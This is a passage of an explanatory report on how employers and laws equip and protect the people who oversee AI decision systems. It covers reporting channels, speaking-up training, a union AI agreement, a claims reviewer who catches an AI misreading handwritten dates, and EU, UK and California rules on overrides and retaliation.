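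Other staff need to hear about the results too. NASA prints extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, which it says typically receives over 1.5 million reads a year. The US government's audit office, the GAO, suggested in *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) that the railway scheme could do this better. For the insurer, a monthly page listing the faults staff found and what happened to each would probably be enough. It should include concerns that turned out to be unfounded, so that staff can see that reporting one does no harm.

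If the reviewer's manager tells her to stop sending reports, she needs a second contact who does not answer to that manager, such as someone in internal audit or a union representative. The insurer should print both contacts' names and the regulator's on the reporting form, because someone in a dispute with her manager may not want to ask where to find them.

### Teaching staff to speak up and managers to listen

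Airlines developed crew resource management after crashes in which a junior officer had noticed a problem but not pressed the captain about it. The training teaches crews to state a concern plainly, propose an action and repeat the concern if nobody responds. Some hospitals teach a "two-challenge rule", under which staff who raise a concern twice without getting a proper answer take it to someone else or stop the procedure.

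Trainees generally like such courses, but the effect on their behaviour is less certain. Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed 28 published accounts and found mixed results for learning and behaviour. They could not tell whether the training improved safety. In a randomised trial by Raemer and colleagues (2016), 71 practising anaesthetists took part in a simulated operation. Those who had attended a workshop on speaking up did not challenge colleagues significantly more than those who had not.

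Longer programmes that change daily routines look more promising. A 2010 study of 108 US veterans' hospitals by Neily and colleagues found that surgical death rates fell by 18 per cent in the 74 that had completed team training and by 7 per cent in the 34 that had not. Staff learned to challenge each other about risks, but they also introduced checklists, briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. The study did not assign hospitals at random, and it can't separate the effect of speaking up from the effects of the other changes.

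#### A randomised trial of manager conversations

Another approach is to change how managers behave. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial with over 500 teams and more than 4,300 employees at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis.

For six weeks in autumn 2021, managers in two groups received emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings. One group also received a one-page guide to discussing each person's needs and ambitions, and the other received a guide to removing obstacles to people's work, such as competing goals and technology problems. Managers in a control group learned only that researchers were studying meeting habits.

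Fernandez Castro's dissertation gives the detailed results. Employees rated from 0 to 100 how safe they felt sharing feedback with colleagues and how much they thought their team valued different perspectives. Conversations about needs raised the average score, which started at about 83, by about 1.7 points, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 3.2. Conversations about tasks raised it by about 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Conversations about needs helped most in teams that started with low scores, while those about tasks helped teams that started in the middle.

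A separate survey measured whether people felt free to speak their minds in the company without fear of negative consequences. Neither kind of conversation had a significant effect on the answers. This measure is closer to the claims reviewer's situation, because her report has to go outside her own team. The researchers also measured attitudes, meetings and staff moves, but not how many problems people raised or errors they prevented.

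An effect this small is still useful when achieving it takes a few emails and some of a manager's time. But an insurer that only trains managers to listen should not expect many more reports.

| Measure | Effect on attitudes | Effect on speaking up | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Better labour relations at one railway site | Over 10,000 aviation reports in a typical month | Unknown in aviation; about 24% fewer incidents at one railway site |
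| Protection from punishment | Not measured | Reports halved in two countries when people lost confidence in it | Not measured |
| Speaking-up training | Trainees like it | Mixed; no clear gain in a trial of 71 anaesthetists | Surgical deaths fell more in hospitals with wider team training |
| Power to stop the line | Not measured | Nearly a dozen calls per worker per shift at one plant | No separate estimate |
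| Manager conversations | Up about 1.7 points out of 100 | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these results comes from a test with people who supervise an AI system. NASA's scheme comes closest, because pilots use it to report problems with cockpit automation, among many other things.

### What Kaiser Permanente and its unions agreed

Nobody asked the claims reviewer what the system should look for before her employer bought it. Kaiser Permanente, the health care company whose advice-line nurses complained about call times, has agreed to involve some of its staff earlier. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed Kaiser's negotiations with the Alliance of Health Care Unions and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees.

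The two sides approved an AI agreement in August 2025. They then fell out over pay, and there were two strikes, one of which lasted four weeks. In March 2026 they nevertheless added the AI agreement to each local union contract. It has two main parts:

- **A national task force.** Five union and five management members hear about planned technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. They can discuss concerns, including about the use of AI in hiring and discipline, and make recommendations.
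- **Stronger local teams.** Kaiser already has more than 3,500 teams in which front-line staff and managers meet to improve their work. The agreement provides training to help them suggest uses for AI, and a better database so that other teams can see their ideas.

The agreement also commits Kaiser to telling the unions about new AI that monitors staff performance. It describes AI as a complement to professional judgement, with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate".

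The unions did not get everything they wanted. They asked for a say from the "inception" of a project, when someone first defines the problem. Managers doubted that this was practical, partly because different parts of Kaiser buy their own technology. The unions also repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. A team that doesn't know which of its tools use AI will find it hard to report a pattern in those tools' mistakes.

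The right to override AI was also contentious. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians already have legal authority over their decisions. Union members asked about staff without licences, and the final text mentions "professional practice" to include them. But it does not state who may override what, and it gives nobody the power to pause a tool.

Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but they write that its statement of values sets no clear, enforceable rules. The task force can only make recommendations, and the two sides did not decide who would pass ideas and warnings between it and the local teams. Kochan had advised both sides before the talks, and both could comment on a draft of the study. There is no evidence yet on whether the agreement has changed a purchase, led more staff to report faults or protected a patient.

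Some unions have won firmer terms. *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, by Kresge, Rader and colleagues, collects examples from US contracts. One nurses' contract requires the employer to seek the union's input before buying software for nursing. Under an air traffic controllers' agreement, a joint group makes decisions about a tool for spacing aircraft, and union representatives have the same access to its data as managers. The guide also proposes that universities let an elected board of staff and students veto purchases and have harmful systems withdrawn. These clauses show what unions have asked for or employers have signed, but they don't show whether fewer people were harmed as a result.

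To start on a smaller scale, the insurer could have two reviewers spend a week running past claims through the system and writing down everything that annoys them. It could then ask the provider to fix the worst problems before it renews the contract.

### Three wrong refusals in one week

On Thursday afternoon the claims reviewer opens a claim for a burst pipe. The system recommends refusal because it has dated the damage to before the policy began on 12 March. The plumber's handwritten invoice gives the date as 17 March. She remembers two similar claims from earlier in the week and looks them up. In all three, the system has read a 7 as a 1.

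She overrides the third recommendation, as she did the first two. Then she sends a note: "The system recommended refusing three claims this week for damage before cover. It misread a handwritten 7 each time. I've attached the claim numbers."

She also holds recommendations to refuse a claim because of a handwritten date. The system makes two or three of these a day, and a colleague takes about 50 minutes to settle them by hand.

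The recipient reads the note that afternoon, opens the three claims and confirms the error. Three cases could still be a coincidence, so he extends the hold and asks an analyst to search for more. He also tells the provider and asks it to warn other insurers that use the system, who would otherwise go unwarned, as TWA's pilots did in 1974.

On Friday the analyst finds 120 recommendations of this type in the ten weeks since the last update. Checking them takes eight hours, at four minutes each. The system misread the date in 50 of them. The reviewer had corrected 30 of those, about three a week, without seeing the connection until now. In the other 20 cases, the customer received a refusal. The analyst finds no such errors before the update, which suggests that the update caused them.

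At £5,000 per missed error, those 20 refusals cost £100,000, or £2,000 per working day. Even if only one such concern in 20 proved correct, a hold would save an average of £100 a day for 50 minutes' work.

The following week, the insurer phones all 20 customers instead of waiting for them to appeal. It pays the claims, explains the mistake and asks what the delay cost them, such as hotel bills or a loan. The analyst also checks 100 handwritten claims that the system paid, because it could have misread a 7 as a 1 and paid £100 instead of £700. If four of them were underpaid, the insurer has to check more claims.

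By the next Thursday, the recipient has told the reviewer how many cases the search found, what the customers will receive and why the hold is still in place. Her colleagues receive a short note with a picture of a misread date. The three claims go into the training set, and altered copies of them become seeded errors.

When the provider sends a fix, the insurer tests it on the 120 claims, whose right answers it now knows, and on new claims the provider has not seen. If the fix passes, the recipient lifts the hold and has someone recheck a sample for the next month.

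The search might instead have found only the three errors she reported. The recipient should then lift the hold, show her the figures and thank her. She has lost two minutes and the insurer a few hours. If someone remarks that she wasted time, she will probably not report the next pattern, which may be real.

### Signs that a channel exists only on paper

A policy can include every rule above and still achieve nothing. These signs are fairly easy to check:

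- **Staff cannot name the recipient.** A manager can ask five people on an ordinary morning.
- **Reporting does not reduce the quota.** A reviewer who still has to clear 400 claims pays for each report with her own checking time.
- **Nobody has ever used the pause.** In a system that makes about 160 errors a month, a year without a single hold is a bad sign.
- **Most cases end with a reminder to staff.** If the usual answer is "please take more care", the recipient is probably treating faults in the system as faults in the reviewer.
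- **The insurer closes a case when the provider replies.** It should stay open until someone has found and paid the affected customers.
- **The same fault keeps coming back.** Three reports about handwritten dates in six months mean that the first two answers did not work.
- **People who report do worse afterwards.** Someone outside the department should compare their appraisals, shifts and departures with those of their colleagues.

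The insurer can also run a drill in which a director picks a real fault that the provider has already fixed, asks a reviewer to report it as if it were new, and times each step. Suppose the receipt arrives in a minute, a person reads the report after nine working days, and nobody searches for other affected customers. On the earlier figures, a fault like the misread dates would cause about four more families to be wrongly refused before anyone read the report.

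## What the law requires and whom it protects

A reviewer can lose the protection of her employer's own rules when a budget is cut or a manager leaves. Legislators have tried to give overseers firmer protection through three kinds of rules. Some require a human to be involved in a decision, some require that person to be able to do the job, and some forbid her employer from punishing her for doing it.

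A law that only requires a person to be involved can make an overseer's position worse, because the overseer may sign off on outputs and take the blame for errors without being able to check anything. A law that requires overseers to be able to intervene helps more, but a well-trained nurse with an override button may still leave a wrong output alone if she could lose a promotion for pressing it. Rules against punishing overseers who intervene are the rarest of the three.

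### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and employers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits.

Article 14 applies to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

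- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to do the job, and to give them "the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and tell staff and their representatives before using it at work.

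Together, the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs to know and the power she needs to act. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act sets no limit on workload. Neither article prohibits an employer from disciplining an overseer for overriding the system.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and never substantially modifies it may therefore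 never have to meet Article 26.

The claims reviewer would probably fall outside these duties even if she worked in the EU. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not settling home insurance claims.

#### Who has to counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act gives the duty on automation bias to the party with less control over it. Only Article 14 mentions the bias, so only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias appears in the deployer's offices, where the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions.

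They argue that deployers should share the duty, because the competence and support that Article 26 requires can only be understood by reference to Article 14. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it. They also worry that providers will try to create awareness merely by adding a warning to the manual. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In experiments, general warnings have helped only a little, which supports their view.

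A provider might also protect itself by encouraging too much distrust, with a system that constantly tells overseers to doubt it. The overseers would then reject correct outputs more often, which would harm the deployer and the people whose cases they decided wrongly.

Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision does not prove automation bias; the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-creating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, and expect courts to rely on psychologists who study the working conditions. Those experts could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. A log of 400 decisions a day, at about a minute each, would be hard to explain. An employer that plants errors to test its overseers would already have better evidence, whether or not it helped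 the employer's case.

Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider counts a hiring tool as fair if it selects women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so it fails because the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. But the difference is only one person, and an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law would not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she approves the list, an investigator can't easily tell whether she used her judgement or deferred to the tool.

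### How courts tell a decision from a signature

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person affected consents. Companies often argue that Article 22 does not apply because a member of staff was involved, so courts have had to decide how much involvement is enough.

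In the SCHUFA case, a German woman was refused a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, this holds even if someone at the bank has full power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an employer can meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

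Under the ruling, formal authority is a weak defence, but reliance on the system is hard to measure. The claims reviewer accepts about 94 per cent of recommendations, and a court can't tell from that figure alone whether she relies heavily on the system or checks each claim properly.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human review of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for possible fraud, and the company said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff had a real influence on the outcome, or explained what qualifications and knowledge they had. In practice, a company that relies on a human check needs evidence of what its reviewers do.

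Regulators can also impose large penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

The UK put the test into legislation with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies the test has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

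Guidance on AI and data protection from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, predates the Act but gives more detail. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider all the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The claims reviewer has the authority, and her years of settling claims give her the competence. But with 72 seconds a claim, she can't consider all the information, so the insurer would have trouble calling her involvement meaningful on the longer files.

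If the reviewer's involvement is not meaningful, UK law may still allow the decisions. The 2025 Act permits most automated decisions with safeguards, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The insurer would have to tell customers about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These rights protect the customer, and the reviewer benefits only indirectly, if the insurer decides that giving her more time is easier than handling the challenges.

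An employer that may have to prove real involvement should keep several kinds of record:

- how long overseers spend on cases of different lengths;
- which documents they open before deciding;
- what happens to their overrides, including those a supervisor reverses;
- how many seeded errors they catch, and how many correct outputs they reject.

### A rule that protects the overseer

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive contains all three kinds of rule. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use algorithms to assign work, set pay and suspend accounts. Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

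Article 10 covers the staff who oversee those algorithms. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must also have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions effectively, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override those decisions. Article 10 protects these staff from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for carrying out their oversight duties.

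That last phrase covers more than overrides, since an overseer who reports that a system penalises drivers for being ill is also doing her job. The words "or its equivalent" seem to extend the protection to overseers who are contractors, since a company can end their contracts without formally dismissing them. The requirement for enough staff is also unusual, because most oversight rules describe the overseer but don't address her workload.

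Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. A company is more likely to act on an overseer's warning if the law requires it to.

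A directive requires governments to pass national laws, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia were the only three of 27 countries that had adopted the required laws. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, but few were likely to pass it in time. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country passes the required laws, an overseer there generally can't enforce Article 10 against a private platform.

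The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in adopting EU rules. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting the rules on whistleblowers. The fine goes to the EU budget, so an overseer who lost her job during the delay would receive none of it.

### California's attempt to protect health workers

California nearly adopted a similar rule for health care in 2026. The California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) concerned clinical decision support systems, which produce predictions or recommendations that inform a patient's care. As amended in June, it would have barred employers from retaliating against a direct patient care worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on, the output". It would also have let workers complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law.

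The protection applied whether a health worker followed the system or rejected it. Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* quotes Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, on the "double bind" it was meant to end, in which health workers are blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists face a similar bind in court.

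The word "solely" would have limited the protection. An employer that could cite a second reason, such as late paperwork, might have argued that the override was not the only cause. The bill also left out people who do not give direct care, such as the case managers who worked with naviHealth's length-of-stay tool.

#### The bar on blaming the overseer

AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits by patients. Suppose a tool wrongly rates a patient with a dangerous infection as stable, a nurse does not override the rating, and the patient suffers lasting harm. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's mistake and the injury and so frees the developer from liability.

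The bill would have barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. Defendants could still have presented evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how far other people were at fault. If a jury held the developer 70 per cent responsible and the nurse 30 per cent, the bill would have left those shares unchanged but stopped the developer from using the nurse's share to avoid liability for its own.

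The change would probably have mattered most in claims against developers, because a hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence anyway. A California law summarised in GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025) already prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have prevented them from escaping liability by arguing that a person should have stopped it.

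#### The arguments for and against

The California Nurses Association, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that nurses have a professional duty to speak up for patients and need protection when they do. Its parent union also wanted to stop companies from scapegoating whoever had used the tool. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president said employers want machines to overrule nurses and want nurses "to stay quiet about it".

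Hospitals, doctors' groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) warned that health workers could override a tool without review or supervision, and that a hospital could be held liable for using discipline or peer review to correct a worker's mistake. The association also objected to a duty to disclose how each tool worked, which it considered paperwork of little use for older software. Opponents did not want to discourage tools that might save money at a time of federal health cuts.

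Ortega replied that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care, the skill expected of a reasonably careful professional. The June text supports this because it left that duty unchanged, but the reply did not fully answer the hospitals. If a nurse dismisses a correct warning and a patient dies, her override and her possible lapse in care are the same act. Anyone deciding whether the hospital had punished her for overriding the warning or for poor care would first have to judge whether her decision was reasonable.

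Capitol Weekly reports that state agencies also expected costs, estimated at $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year for the public health department and $3 million to $7 million for the Labor Commissioner. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) shows that by late August the bill's official summary no longer included the disclosure section. The California Legislature kept the ban on the superseding-cause defence in the final text and passed the bill on 31 August.

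#### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He did not mention the bill's ban on blaming the overseer in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown.

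His stated reason is fair, since the hospitals had raised the same difficulty, but it is also fairly narrow. A later bill could address it by having the relevant licensing board judge whether an override met the standard of care and leaving the Labor Commissioner to decide whether the employer retaliated. Newsom had vetoed a bill on the same subject, the California Legislature's *AB 858* (2022), four years earlier.

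### What California enacted instead

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, another bill the nurses' union had sponsored. It requires health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still use independent judgement when a system informs a patient's care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that legally requires a licence, and from directing unlicensed staff in such work.

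In April the bill would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July the bill had softened this requirement to "reasonable steps," according to a later analysis by the board. The professions' existing regulators enforce the duty.

AB 1979 gives a nurse the right to use her own judgement, but it does not specifically protect her if her manager dislikes the result. She could argue that a hospital that punishes overrides is failing to take reasonable steps. A regulator would then have to agree and act, and even then she might not get her job back.

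Other laws signed that day protect workers evaluated by automated systems. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026, CalMatters) reports that seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for became law. Both vetoed bills would have protected health workers.

The best known of the new laws is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) reports that the reviewer must use other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews or personnel files. The worker must receive written notice that names a person who can explain the decision.

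Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. He called its notification requirements "unfocused" and its restrictions too broad, HR Dive reported. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the new version because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

SB 947 requires other evidence, which makes it stronger than a rule that someone must sign. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that the system dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override it. Under SB 947, the ability to override would not be enough if the company relied primarily on the system.

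The person who corroborates the decision may still have only the system's own numbers to check it against, a weakness SmarterArticles also raises. If a personnel file consists mostly of productivity scores from the same system, reading it adds little independent evidence. The law also makes the manager responsible for checking the system but does not specifically protect her if she refuses to confirm a dismissal her employer wants.

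SB 947 could still help an overseer in one situation. If an insurer's software marked a reviewer for dismissal because of her override rate, a human would have to find other evidence that she was doing the job badly. The new law would not apply if her manager disliked her overrides and dismissed her without using software.

### The proposed federal right to override

The *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would go further than AB 2575. It would cover organisations that employ health professionals, including health plans and the people who make their coverage decisions. It could therefore apply to reviewers like Cigna's doctors, who never meet the patient.

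An employer would have to let professionals override an output in good time when they judged it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. It would also have to train them on when and how to override the system and on its likely biases. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union, would meet every quarter to review how the policy worked.

The ban on punishment covers not only dismissal but also poor appraisals, missed promotions and heavier schedules. The bill takes its burden of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. A worker would have to show that her override contributed to the employer's action, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A second reason for the action might have been enough to defeat her claim under AB 2575, which used the word "solely",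 but under this bill the employer would have to prove that the second reason was sufficient to lead to the same action.

The Department of Labor could impose penalties of up to $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeat violation. Workers could also sue, with damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each override they were punished for and up to $100,000 for retaliation against someone who complained.

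One provision of the bill might hinder good oversight. It would bar employers from sharing override data about an identifiable professional, except with patients or in legal proceedings. This would stop managers from circulating a ranking of who disagrees with the AI. Depending on how regulators read "sharing", it might also stop an expert from rechecking one nurse's overrides to find out whether she needs help. The bill expressly allows employers to review how well the AI performs.

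Congress has not passed the bill. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### What whistleblower law adds

An overseer who has no right to override an AI system may still have legal protection when she reports a problem with it. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer then treats the reporter badly, it must prove that the report was not the reason.

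UK law protects a worker who reports information that she reasonably believes shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety, among other things. She must also reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. The claims reviewer's note about misread dates would probably qualify, because the insurer owed those customers money and the problem affected more than one family.

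Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose wrongdoing, so they don't cover the 30 overrides she made before she wrote the note. Correcting a claim doesn't disclose anything. Her manager could mark her down for slow work without mentioning the report.

Protection under these laws also depends on what counts as wrongdoing. A system that makes mistakes on 2 per cent of claims may be lawful, and so may a quota of 400 claims a day. Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't apply to employers with stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, so an overseer who reports before then that she has had no training may not be reporting a breach of the Act.

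Some newer laws protect only people who work for AI developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of companies that build the most advanced models if they report catastrophic risks. It does not cover a nurse or claims reviewer who uses such a model at work, even though that person may be the first to see the model fail.

| Overseer | Must the employer equip her? | Specific protection for an override | Protection for a report |
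|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewer at a UK home insurer | Only indirectly, if the insurer wants to show meaningful involvement | None | Yes, if she reasonably believes it shows a legal breach and serves the public interest |
| Caseworker who checks benefit decisions in the EU | Yes, from December 2027 for new systems and August 2030 for older ones | None in the AI Act | Yes, for breaches of EU law in the listed fields |
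| Reviewer of account suspensions at a delivery platform in Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes, for breaches of EU law in the listed fields |
| Nurse at a hospital in California | The hospital must take reasonable steps to preserve her judgement | None, after the veto of AB 2575 | Yes, for complaints to the hospital about patient safety |

The gap in the third column matters less in some places than in others. In most of Europe, an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss an established employee, and a well-founded override is a poor reason to dismiss someone. Most American employees can lose their jobs for any reason the law does not forbid, so an overseer there needs the protection of a specific rule, a union contract or an employer that wants her to disagree. General dismissal law also does little about milder penalties, such as a low bonus or a bad shift, which can lead an overseer to stop overriding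 the system.
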